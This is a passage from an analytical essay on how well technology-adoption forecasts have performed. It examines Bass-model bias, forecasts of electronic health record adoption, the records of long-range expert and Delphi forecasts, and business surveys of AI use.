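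AI may have specific drawbacks as well as specific benefits. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients. Doctors can order a cheap stress test or go straight to catheterization, a more expensive and invasive but more accurate test. In their hypothetical example, doctors and administrators both want the stress test first when the AI predicts a 15% risk. At 50%, doctors still want the stress test first, but administrators prefer to go straight to catheterization. Better predictions can therefore create a conflict, and a hospital may delay adopting the AI to avoid it. A framework that scores hospitals on digital maturity would not capture this obstacle, which arises because people with different interests share the decision.

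Official surveys allow a more direct test of whether sector order carries over from one technology to another. Eurostat has asked enterprises about cloud computing, robots and AI, so a tester can rank the same sectors on each and calculate r. The cloud computing ranking should predict the AI ranking fairly well, because many AI tools run as cloud services. The robot ranking should predict it poorly, because robots are most useful in factories, and manufacturing came second to last among the seven US sectors whose AI use Allen compared.

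A high correlation may reflect differences in firm size rather than in sectors' general readiness. Large firms tend to adopt many technologies early, so a sector with many large firms may lead every time for that reason alone. To check this, the tester should repeat the comparison among firms of similar size. If the correlation disappears, firm size explained it, and the single-factor baseline would predict as well as the whole framework.

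Comparisons over longer periods are harder because sector definitions change. Jovanovic and Rousseau had to end their IT series in 2001 partly because the official industry classification changed. The new system created an "information" sector by combining publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and other activities that the old one had kept apart. That sector now leads in AI use, but it has no single counterpart in the earlier computer data. To reconstruct it, a tester has to choose which old industries to include before looking at the results, because the choice could change the sector's rank.

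## How adoption curves fitted to early data have performed

The histories of electricity and computers are long enough for a backtest, but a forecaster facing a new technology has data from only its first few years. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to that data and extend it. Marketing researchers have done this since 1969, mostly with the Bass model, and have also studied how these forecasts go wrong.

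### The Bass model

Frank Bass developed his model to forecast sales of consumer durables. In it, some people adopt because of advertising or their own judgment, and others because earlier adopters influence them. If N is the share of potential users who have adopted so far, the share who adopt in the next year is:

new adopters = (p + q · N/m) · (m − N)

Here m is the ceiling, written L in the logistic formula. The *coefficient of innovation* p is the chance that an eventual adopter who has not yet adopted does so in a given year without influence from others. The *coefficient of imitation* q measures how much the chance of adopting rises as adoption spreads.

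Suppose the ceiling m is 80%, p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. In the first year, 0.01 × 80, or 0.8% of potential users, adopt. Once 40% have adopted, which is half the ceiling, each remaining adopter has a 21% chance of adopting in the next year (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5), so another 8.4% of potential users adopt. Once 70% have adopted, only 10% are left to adopt, and 3.6% do so in the next year. If p is zero and some people have already adopted, the Bass curve is a logistic curve with growth rate q.

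A sector framework could in principle adjust each parameter separately. A subsidy might raise p, strong competition might raise q, and a legal ban on some uses would lower m, the market potential. But *Evaluating the Applications of Health Information Technologies in China* notes that the standard model keeps m constant, and that assumption is doubtful for a technology that keeps improving.

### Estimates that drift

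Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and refitted it as they added later observations. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the imitation coefficient q fell by about 10%, and the innovation coefficient p rose by about 15%. They also report that the ceilings estimated in earlier studies were often close to the level of adoption in the last year of data, which makes adoption appear nearly complete regardless of when the data end.

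Estimates from real data could drift this way for many reasons, such as a growing population or falling prices. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore simulated adoption data that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier or adoption was further from the ceiling, and smaller when there were more data points.

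Applied to the example above, errors of this size would give an m of 64%, a p of 0.008 and a q of 0.52. The continuous version of the model then gives these waiting times:

| Adoption reaches | True curve | Biased curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 years | 6.5 years |
| 40% | 9.1 years | 8.9 years |
| 50% | 10.3 years | 10.4 years |
| 60% | 11.8 years | 13.1 years |
| 70% | 13.8 years | Never |

The errors in the three parameters almost cancel out up to 50% adoption, so the biased curve is good enough for forecasting when a sector reaches that threshold. But it puts the 60% crossing more than a year too late and never reaches 70%, though actual adoption does. In another sector with a true ceiling of 60%, the same bias would put the ceiling at 48%, so the curve would never reach 50%.

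### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute the bias to *ill-conditioning*, which means that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters. Multiplying out the Bass formula shows where the information is missing:

new adopters = p · m + (q − p) · N − (q/m) · N²

The last term describes how growth slows as adoption nears the ceiling. When adoption is at a tenth of the ceiling, this term is a tenth as large as q · N. In the example, 8% of potential users have adopted at that point, and the term lowers the next year's new adopters from 3.9% to 3.6%. A survey with a standard error of one or two points can't reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points.

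Adoption curves that end at very different levels can therefore look the same at first. Both curves in the next table start at 5% with p set to zero, but one has a ceiling of 100% and a q of 0.40, while the other has a ceiling of 50% and a q of 0.46.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 20.6% |
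| 8 | 56.4% | 40.7% |
| 12 | 86.5% | 48.3% |

The curves stay within half a point of each other for the first four years, so a chance dip or rise in the year 4 survey could make either ceiling appear to fit better.

A more elaborate model doesn't help. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more. Taking the ceiling from outside the data should help, for example from a survey of which firms have any use for the technology. The forecaster then has to defend the ceiling as a judgment, and can publish results for several ceilings.

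A close fit to past data doesn't show that a curve's estimated coefficients are reliable. Kharrazi (2018), in *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, fitted Bass curves to nine years of data on eight stages of computerization, from no core systems to fully paperless care. The overall fit was good, with an adjusted R² of 0.91, but the estimated imitation coefficient, q, was 0.505 for stage 4, 0.354 for stage 5 and practically zero for stages 6 and 7, which few hospitals had reached. Kharrazi declines to interpret the coefficients for stages 6 and 7, but the paper's forecasts to 2035 depend heavily on them.

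### Short-range forecasts

Forecasts for the next year or two are much easier, because curves with different ceilings are still close together. *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting* (Franses, 2003) compared four statistical versions of the Bass model on the twelve series from Van den Bulte and Lilien, using observations held back from the fitting. Forecasts one period ahead improved substantially when the model included autoregressive terms, which carry recent values or errors forward. Some versions gave biased forecasts further ahead, so Franses simulated many possible paths instead, which gave quite accurate forecasts two periods ahead.

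These results support using fitted curves for a sector already close to its threshold, but they provide little evidence about how well the curves work for a sector at 5% adoption that needs another decade to reach it.

### Borrowing a curve from another product

Before a technology has any history of its own, forecasters often take p and q from comparable products. Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006), in *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, point out that companies need a forecast early, when they have the least data. They also list published coefficients for earlier medical equipment. The value of q was 0.510 for ultrasound imaging and 0.738 for mammography, and p was practically zero for both.

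Electronic health records offer a test of these analogies. According to *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption*, published by the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, 20.8% of office-based physicians had some kind of electronic record system in 2004. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, a forecast using ultrasound's q would have put adoption at 50% after 2.6 years, and one using mammography's q after 1.8 years. Adoption was actually 48.3% in 2009 and 51% in 2010, so the two forecasts would have been about three and four years too early.

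The own-trend baseline would have done better. Fitted to the 2004, 2005 and 2006 surveys, it reaches 50% in 2010.

Both analogies came from the same sector as the forecast. Ford and colleagues explain that a record system changes the work of everyone in a practice, and suggest that it might spread slowly, as electric motors did in factories, where their use required whole industries to reorganize. The amount of reorganization a technology requires may therefore matter more than its sector when choosing an analogy. Combining several technologies, as Arnon did for generative AI, averages out the peculiarities of each one, but it cannot correct for differences from AI that they all share.

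### Four forecasts of physicians' records

In April 2004, President Bush set a goal of electronic health records nationwide within ten years. Ford and colleagues asked whether this was realistic for practices of ten or fewer physicians, where nearly 60% of physicians worked. They estimated p and q from three data points: one adoption figure each for 2001 and 2002, and an average of 18.3% from four studies for 2003. They concluded that small practices would not reach universal adoption by 2014, and that under conditions at the time, adoption would level off at 90% around 2024.

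Ford and colleagues also raised and lowered each yearly figure by one standard deviation of the survey estimates, which produced an optimistic curve that levels off at 95% and a conservative one that levels off at 87%. This range reflects uncertainty about adoption in 2001 to 2003. It doesn't allow for a wrong model or a change in policy, which are usually larger sources of error over 20 years.

Ford and colleagues also drew a policy conclusion that the method cannot support. The optimistic curve had a much higher q and a slightly lower p than the others, which they took as a sign that influence among physicians matters more than outside pressure. But the curves differ only because the team shifted three data points. The higher q describes a steeper line through those points and is not evidence about what persuades physicians.

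Blavin and Buntin (2013), in *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records*, report that Ford and other coauthors updated the forecast in 2009 with data from 13 studies and predicted that 47% of physicians in small practices would have a system by 2014. A logistic curve from 18.3% in 2003 to 90% in 2024 passes through about 61% in 2014, so the extra data seem to have lowered the forecast considerably.

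Also in 2009, Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered physicians and hospitals bonus payments from 2011 for using qualifying record systems and later penalized those who did not. *Estimated Effect on Direct Spending and Revenues of Title IV*, by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation, forecast that 85% of physicians would adopt by 2014 with the law and 40% without it. For 2019, the figures were 90% and 65%.

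Blavin and Buntin ran the fourth forecast themselves. At a two-day meeting in November 2010, 18 experts gave independent estimates, discussed the anonymous results and then estimated again. Their average forecasts for 2014, for physicians with at least a "basic" system, were:

- 73% in primary care practices with more than ten physicians
- 50% in smaller primary care practices
- 49% among all other specialists

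The average, weighted by the number of physicians in each group, is 52%. Individual experts' forecasts varied widely, from 15% to 80% for small primary care practices.

### What counted as having a record system

ONC measured adoption in three ways. The "any" category counts every system that keeps records at least partly in electronic form, except those used only for billing. A "basic" system must perform a set of functions, including clinical notes, drug orders, and viewing laboratory and imaging results. A "certified" system meets federal requirements. In 2014, 83% of office-based physicians had any system, 74% had a certified one and 51% had a basic one.

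Heisey-Grove and Patel (2015), in *Any, Certified, and Basic*, explain that the basic figure was so low mainly because only six in ten physicians could view imaging results electronically, while more than eight in ten had each of the other functions. They suggest that some of the listed functions matter mainly to certain specialties. If so, the definition capped the basic figure below 100%.

Their figures also show that physicians working alone had the lowest adoption of any practice size in 2014. Of these physicians, 64% used any system, 55% used a certified one and less than a third used a basic one. Adoption in small practices as a whole must therefore have been at least 64% for any system and 55% for certified ones. Fewer than half of physicians in practices of two to five had a basic system.

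| Forecast for 2014 | Predicted | Any system | Certified | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass model (2009), small practices | 47% | At least 64% | At least 55% | Probably under half |
| Budget Office, with the law | 85% | 83% | 74% | 51% |
| Budget Office, without the law | 40% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Expert panel, basic systems | 52% | 83% | 74% | 51% |

The Budget Office forecast was 2, 11 or 34 percentage points too high, depending on how adoption is defined. Certified systems are the closest match to what the office was forecasting, which was adoption of systems that qualified for payments. According to a letter from the Congressional Budget Office (2009), the office expected in December 2008 that 40% of physicians would adopt by 2019 without a law. A month later it raised that estimate to 65%, because the bill set a less stringent standard.

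The updated Bass forecast was at least 17 points too low if adoption means having any system, but it may have been about right or even too high if adoption means having a basic one. Ford and colleagues also predicted more broadly that small practices would miss the 2014 goal, and this was correct under every definition.

Their forecast for 2024 also did well. ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) reports that 95% of office-based physicians had some system and 91% had a certified one. No breakdown of the 95% by practice size is available, but we can calculate a lower limit for small practices. If they now employ only 40% of physicians, and every physician who did not report a system works in a small practice, adoption there would still be about 88%, within the range of 87% to 95% forecast in 2006.

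Even the 2024 figure for certified systems depends on how analysts treat "don't know" answers. In NCHS's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*, 83.6% of physicians said their system was certified and another 9.8% said they didn't know.

The definitions also changed. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* counts basic systems up to 2013 and certified systems from 2014. Physician adoption therefore appears to jump from 48% to 74% in a year, although the share with a basic system rose by only about two points. A Bass curve fitted to this series would greatly overestimate q. ONC has since announced in *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008-2024* that it will publish no further formal reports on physician adoption, so longer-range forecasts will need another source of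 outcome data.

### Levels, trends and order

The expert panel's forecast for basic systems in 2014 was off by only one point, partly through luck. The next table compares the panel's weighted forecasts with the own-trend baseline, fitted to the surveys from 2006 to 2009, the last full years before the panel met.

| Year | Panel | Own trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 36.0% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
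| 2013 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 48.1% |
| 2014 | 51.6% | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| 2015 | 59.8% | 62.4% | 53.9% |

The panel's forecasts were too low in 2012 and 2013 and too high in 2015, crossing the actual path near 2014. Their average error over the four years was 3.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the baseline. Blavin and Buntin had argued that expert methods were likely to be more accurate here than economic or statistical ones because nobody had good data on costs and benefits. On this measure, the experts did no better than a line through four surveys. Both forecasts missed the slowdown after 2013, which would be expected if adoption, as defined, had a ceiling below 100%.

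The panel correctly predicted that large practices would stay ahead of small ones. In 2008, 48% of primary care physicians in large practices had at least a basic system, compared with 15% in small practices. This was an easy prediction, however, because the persistence baseline would have given the same order.

Comparing hospitals with physicians' offices is a harder test, and closer to comparing sectors. The Budget Office put adoption in 2009 at 20% for physicians and 10% for hospitals, and expected physicians to still lead in 2014, by 85% to 55%, with the law. Hospitals overtook physicians in 2012, by 44% to 40% for basic systems. By 2014, 97% of hospitals had a certified system, compared with 74% of physicians. The forecast was 42 points too low for hospitals and got the order wrong. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would also have failed. A rule that larger organizations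 adopt first would have correctly picked hospitals, but it would have been wrong in 2008.

### The path without the law

The Budget Office's forecast of 40% adoption without the law cannot be checked against an outcome, because Congress passed the law. Its two forecasts imply that the law would raise physician adoption by 45 percentage points by 2014. Nobody can observe the law's actual effect, but several kinds of evidence suggest it was smaller.

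One approach extends the trend from before the law. A line fitted to the log-odds of adopting any system from 2004 to 2008 projects 77% adoption in 2014, about 6 points below the actual figure. For basic systems, the same method applied to the 2006 to 2008 surveys projects 50%, almost exactly what happened, and adding 2009 raises the projection to 55%. The Budget Office's forecast without the law implies a growth rate k of about 0.20, while adoption of basic systems had been growing at about 0.28.

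These projections assume that growth would have continued at the same rate, which is uncertain. The yearly figures suggest that the law changed the course of adoption. Adoption of any system was about 3 percentage points below its earlier trend in 2010 and 2011, then jumped from 57% to 72% in 2012, the year after payments began. Some physicians may have delayed buying a system until they knew which ones would qualify. In that case, the law first slowed adoption and then sped it up, and the estimated effect depends on the year one chooses.

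Heisey-Grove and Patel found that 47% of physicians who did not plan to apply to the payment program, or were unsure, had a certified system in 2014 anyway. This is only a rough estimate of adoption without the law, because these physicians probably differed from the others and because the law also led vendors to sell certified systems to everyone.

According to a working paper by David Dranove and colleagues, quoted on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, the share of independent hospitals with at least one of two advanced record technologies rose from about 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimate that it would have reached 67% without the payments, so the law added 10 points. Their result is for an earlier year and a different measure, but it also implies that most of the growth would have happened anyway.

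The law also makes the forecast by Ford and colleagues harder to judge. They made it for "current conditions" and wrote that the factors behind adoption were unlikely to change without significant incentives, which the law then provided. The forecast was accurate if read as an unconditional prediction of adoption in 2024, but it can't be tested if read as a conditional one, because its condition failed in 2009. Unless forecasters choose a reading in advance, they can take credit for an accurate number and blame the law for an inaccurate one.

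## What long-range expert forecasts have and have not shown

Most long-range forecasts are harder to grade than those of electronic health records. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019) investigated the question for it in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found little to learn from past forecasts.

Many long-range expert forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate these had to be to count as reliable. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

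Even a precise forecast can lack the data needed to check it. In 1967, a forecaster predicted that there would be 232 million Americans aged 14 and older by 2000. The two available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also rarely put a number on their confidence, so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no baseline either, so a high hit rate could just mean that the predictions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

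Some researchers have graded large collections of forecasts anyway. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference: quantitative forecasts did better, and so did shorter-range ones. But people tend to use quantitative methods where good data exist, so those forecasts may have done better because the questions were easier. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which was to check at least 400 long-term forecasts. He found it hard to learn from too, and wasn't convinced by the random-guessing benchmarks in either study.

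The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise political and economic questions with fixed answer options, so he knew how well random guessing would do. Some questions were about events 25 years ahead. But by the time of his 2005 book, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and the results labeled "long-term" mostly cover three to five years. Accuracy fell toward chance over that range, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

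### Two ways of grading futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was less pessimistic. He asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction and not for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and sorted the predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss." These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with the last column added here:

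| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if that whole group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used hit rates that exclude ambiguous predictions. He considers Heinlein's record bad and Asimov's impressive, since many of Asimov's predictions were far from obvious. He concedes that there is no clear benchmark and that others might judge the records differently. The horizons are uncertain because most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb gave those the author's average horizon.

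Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a different set of futurists, argues that near misses should count as misses and that only truly ambiguous cases should be left out. Under that rule, the hit rates would fall somewhere between those in the last two columns. He also objects to what Arb accepted as a prediction. Arb graded as right, for example, a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which could hardly have turned out wrong. This second objection matters more when comparing the results with precise forecasts, because statements like that can add any number of hits to a collection.

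The gap is wider for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu graded the list they cite and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. In a separate project, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a five-step scale from true to false, and about 12% of their ratings were "true." When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out closest to "true." Karnofsky counted "weakly true" as a success too, and still found almost three failures for every success.

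Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one industry, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time. This gives sector forecasts only tentative support, because Luu picked these people from memory and warns that this may have biased the comparison. An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), instead found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so forecasts about it are of the harder kind.

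### Japan's Delphi surveys

The longest forecasting record covering many fields comes from Japan. Every five years since 1971, the government has asked thousands of experts when they expect certain advances to happen over the next 30 years. The surveys use the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, much as the health records panel did in 2010. The published date for each advance is the median answer.

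According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, later expert panels judged that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The words "at least in part" matter a great deal here. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the status of each survey's topics about 20 years on:

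| Survey | Judged in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The topics changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse. Short-range topics shrank from 24% of the first survey to under 2% of the fifth. Topics about the spread of a technology, rather than its invention, grew from 19% to 27%. These topics are the most similar to a sector adoption forecast. The institute notes that they are hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, so panels often rate them as partly realized.

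"Partly realized" is a generous category. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), by NISTEP, the Japanese institute that runs the surveys, applies it to any topic with several parts if at least one has come true, and to topics worded so loosely that whether they have come true is open to interpretation. In 1992, experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes by 2017, and a panel judged that this had been partly realized by the end of 2009.

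**Dates.** The evaluators did not compare forecast years with actual years. Yokoo explains that it is sometimes difficult to pinpoint when a topic came true. A first successful experiment has a date, but "widespread use" needs an adoption threshold before anyone can date it, and most topics had none. The record therefore contains no errors in years. The nearest substitute is NISTEP's check in 1996 of the first survey's topics, grouped by forecast date:

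| Forecast date | Topics | Fully realized by 1996 | At least partly realized by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

All of these topics had the same 25 years to come true, and those with earlier forecast dates did so more often. The experts could tell nearer advances from more distant ones, which is what discrimination means here.

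Calibration is less clear. If we read a median date as an even chance, at least half of the topics should have come true by their dates. Of the 560 topics due by 1995, about 26% had fully come true by 1996, and about 64% had come true at least in part. The experts were much too optimistic if we count only topics that fully came true, but the results are compatible with good calibration if we also count those that partly did. Even among topics forecast for 1981–1985, only 37% had fully come true more than a decade later.

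**Fields.** NISTEP also broke down the first two surveys by field. Selected results, again as of 1996, are:

| Field | First survey, fully | First survey, at least partly | Second survey, fully | Second survey, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 34% | 65% | 42% | 64% |
| Health and medical care | 19% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| Space | 35% | 57% | 44% | 94% |
| Energy | 13% | 25% | 14% | 24% |
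| Transportation | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |

Forecasts about energy and transportation did poorly in both surveys. Forecasts about information did better than those about health care if only full realization counts, but worse if partial realization counts too. A tester who chose between these definitions after seeing the results could name either field as the more predictable.

The rates for health care are also inflated. The evaluators left out topics with forecast dates after 1996 unless they had already come true, which selects cases by their outcome. In the first survey, this removed 20 of the 103 health topics. Counting them as unrealized lowers the share at least partly realized from 82% to 66%, compared with 61% for information. The lower figure is somewhat unfair to health care, because those 20 topics weren't due yet. A proper comparison would use only the topics that were due, whether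 or not they had come true.

Differences between fields may also reflect how ambitious the topics were. The second survey took place soon after the oil crisis, so many of its energy topics concerned alternatives to oil. Oil prices later settled down, and the alternatives cost too much. One change in prices therefore made many of these forecasts wrong, so counting each as a separate failure overstates the evidence against the experts.

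Long-range expert forecasts have erred in both directions. In 1977, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. They put the date at 2007 or later in the 1992 survey, and at 2023 in the 2009 survey. Experts were too cautious about other work in biology. Shortly before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, they predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Of the 46 life science topics that the fifth survey placed after 2010, panels judged 29 at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Moving every date by the same number of years would not have fixed both kinds of error.

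Some forecasts failed because a different technology met the same need. Experts in 1992 expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004, but other technologies made it unnecessary. A forecast of AI adoption is safer if it names a function, such as preparing a company's accounts, rather than a type of system.

The most recent check is the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), which covers 1,596 topics from the three surveys of the 1990s. The evaluators first searched for evidence such as press releases, then asked experts about the unclear cases. About 70% of the topics had come true at least in part, the same share as before, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the new check included topics from the 1992 survey only if the earlier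 panels had judged them unrealized.

### *The Year 2000*

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), eight judges independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% counted as accurate, though the judges differed greatly in how many they thought had come true. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, and human hibernation for months or years among the worst.

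Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their main list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to happen. They gave the innovations on a separate "less likely" list even odds, give or take a factor of five, or about 17% to 83%, so those on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. If they gave each innovation on the main list a 92.5% chance and 45% happened, their Brier score is 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. Muehlhauser acknowledges a problem with this reading, since Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

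Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, and no more than about half in any other field. He attributes the difference to long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in 1967. If so, a forecaster could look for such trends in advance. But Albright found the pattern after the fact, and Kahn and Wiener claimed the same high confidence for the whole list. The Japanese record only partly supports him. Forecasts about information were fully realized more often than those in most fields, but in the first survey, forecasts about the development of new materials did better, at 49%.

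*The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) also singles out electronics, as the one area where someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have underestimated the pace of change. In materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, the same person would have expected far more change than happened. Kay and Albright can both be right, since a forecaster can correctly predict that computers will spread and still underestimate how fast. Kay adds that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by 1998 but people didn't want them, so someone who correctly forecast that the technology would work would have been wrong to forecast its adoption.

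None of this tests a sector framework directly. The fields describe where an innovation comes from, and "pervasive business use of computers" does not specify whether banks or builders would adopt them first.

### Tipping points for 2025

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) comes closer, because many of its forecasts have an adoption threshold and a date. In March 2015, the Forum asked executives and experts from the information and communications industry when 21 "tipping points" would occur, and received 816 responses. Four of them show how far the forecasts can be scored today:

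| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91% of respondents | No, unless watches count as clothes |
| 90% of the population has regular internet access | 79% | No |
| Driverless cars are 10% of all cars on US roads | 78% | No |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | Depends on what "performs" means |

The internet forecast is the easiest to score. The Forum put the share of the world's population online at 43% in 2015. By 2025 it was about three-quarters, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Reaching the forecast 90% by 2025 would have required a logistic growth rate k of about 0.25, and the actual rate was about 0.13.

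Forecasts for driverless cars missed by far more. In early 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo gave about half a million rides a week. Even if each car gave only ten rides a week, the fleet would be roughly 50,000 cars. Ten percent of US cars would be more than 20 million.

The audit forecast is the only one of the four about a particular business service, and its wording is too ambiguous to settle whether it came true. In late 2025, 33% of US professional services firms, a group that includes accountants, used AI for some purpose. The 30% threshold may have been met if an audit counts whenever the auditor uses AI at any step, but almost certainly was not if the AI has to carry out the audit itself. The clothing forecast is similarly ambiguous, because the Forum's own discussion of it includes the Apple Watch.

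Each percentage is the share of respondents who expected a tipping point by 2025, not the probability they gave it, so the total for all 21 tipping points, 16.2, can't be read as the number they expected by then. If every respondent thought an event had a 60% chance of happening by 2025, all of them might have chosen a date before then, and the table would show 100%. The Forum also calculated an average date for each tipping point, leaving out everyone who answered "never." These averages, which range from 2018 to 2027, are too early because they ignore the chance that a tipping point is never reached. Asking each respondent for a probability would have avoided both problems.

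The Forum's later *Future of Jobs* surveys look more useful for comparing sectors. In them, large employers say which technologies they expect to adopt over the next few years, and the answers are reported by industry. However, a company may drop its plans or count a small trial as adoption. To score the plans, someone would have to ask the same companies later what they had adopted. Without that, a tester can still check whether the industries with the most ambitious plans had the highest use in official surveys. Only the ranking of industries would be comparable, because official surveys such as the BTOS also include small firms.

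### Routine checking at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in each industry ten years ahead and later publishes evaluations of its projections. The evaluations compare projected employment with actual employment and with naive models that extend earlier trends. They provide the outcome data and the baseline that Muehlhauser found missing elsewhere. But the projections are single figures without probabilities, so the evaluations can't test calibration.

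The BLS projections also show how one shared assumption can affect the forecast for every industry. The BLS assumes that the economy will be close to full employment in the target year. Because 2010 followed a deep recession, that assumption alone made the projections of total employment for that year too high. Comparing each industry's projected and actual share of total employment separates this error from errors about particular industries. Suppose the projection was 5 million jobs in an industry out of 160 million overall, and the outcome was 4.5 million out of 144 million. The projected job count was 11% too high, but the projected share was correct, at 3.1%.

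An AI forecaster can do the same by reporting the error for national adoption separately from the error for each sector's lead or lag.

The BLS regularly evaluates its projections and publishes the results whether or not the projections did well. Kahn and Wiener's list was not evaluated until Albright took an interest in it 35 years later.

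## Testing the method on AI adoption since 2023

Three years of BTOS data can test forecasts made six months ahead, though they cannot confirm a forecast for the 2030s. The survey asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they think they will be using it during the next six months. A tester can compare the expected rate with the actual rate six months later, for the whole economy and for each sector.

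The comparison tests firms' intentions, not a sector framework. A firm that has just signed a software contract knows things about its future AI use that no digital maturity score would show. But firms' expectations make a good baseline, because a framework that predicts less accurately than the firms do isn't much use for short-range forecasts.

### Six-month expectations

| Date of forecast | Expected use | Actual use |
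|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | About 6.0% in October 2024 |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% at the end of June 2025 |
| Late December 2025 | 22.4% | 21.7% in late June 2026 |
| April 2026 | 23.0% | 24.6% and 24.2% in October 2026 |

The first forecast comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), a Census Bureau working paper, and the second from Allen. The third is in *The New AI Divide*, an analysis of BTOS data by the office-space company WeWork. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report the fourth in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, and the yearly changes they list imply the 6.0% for October 2024. The October 2026 rates are from Kent Applied, and the lower one dates from after the name changed from AI to "Super Intelligence."

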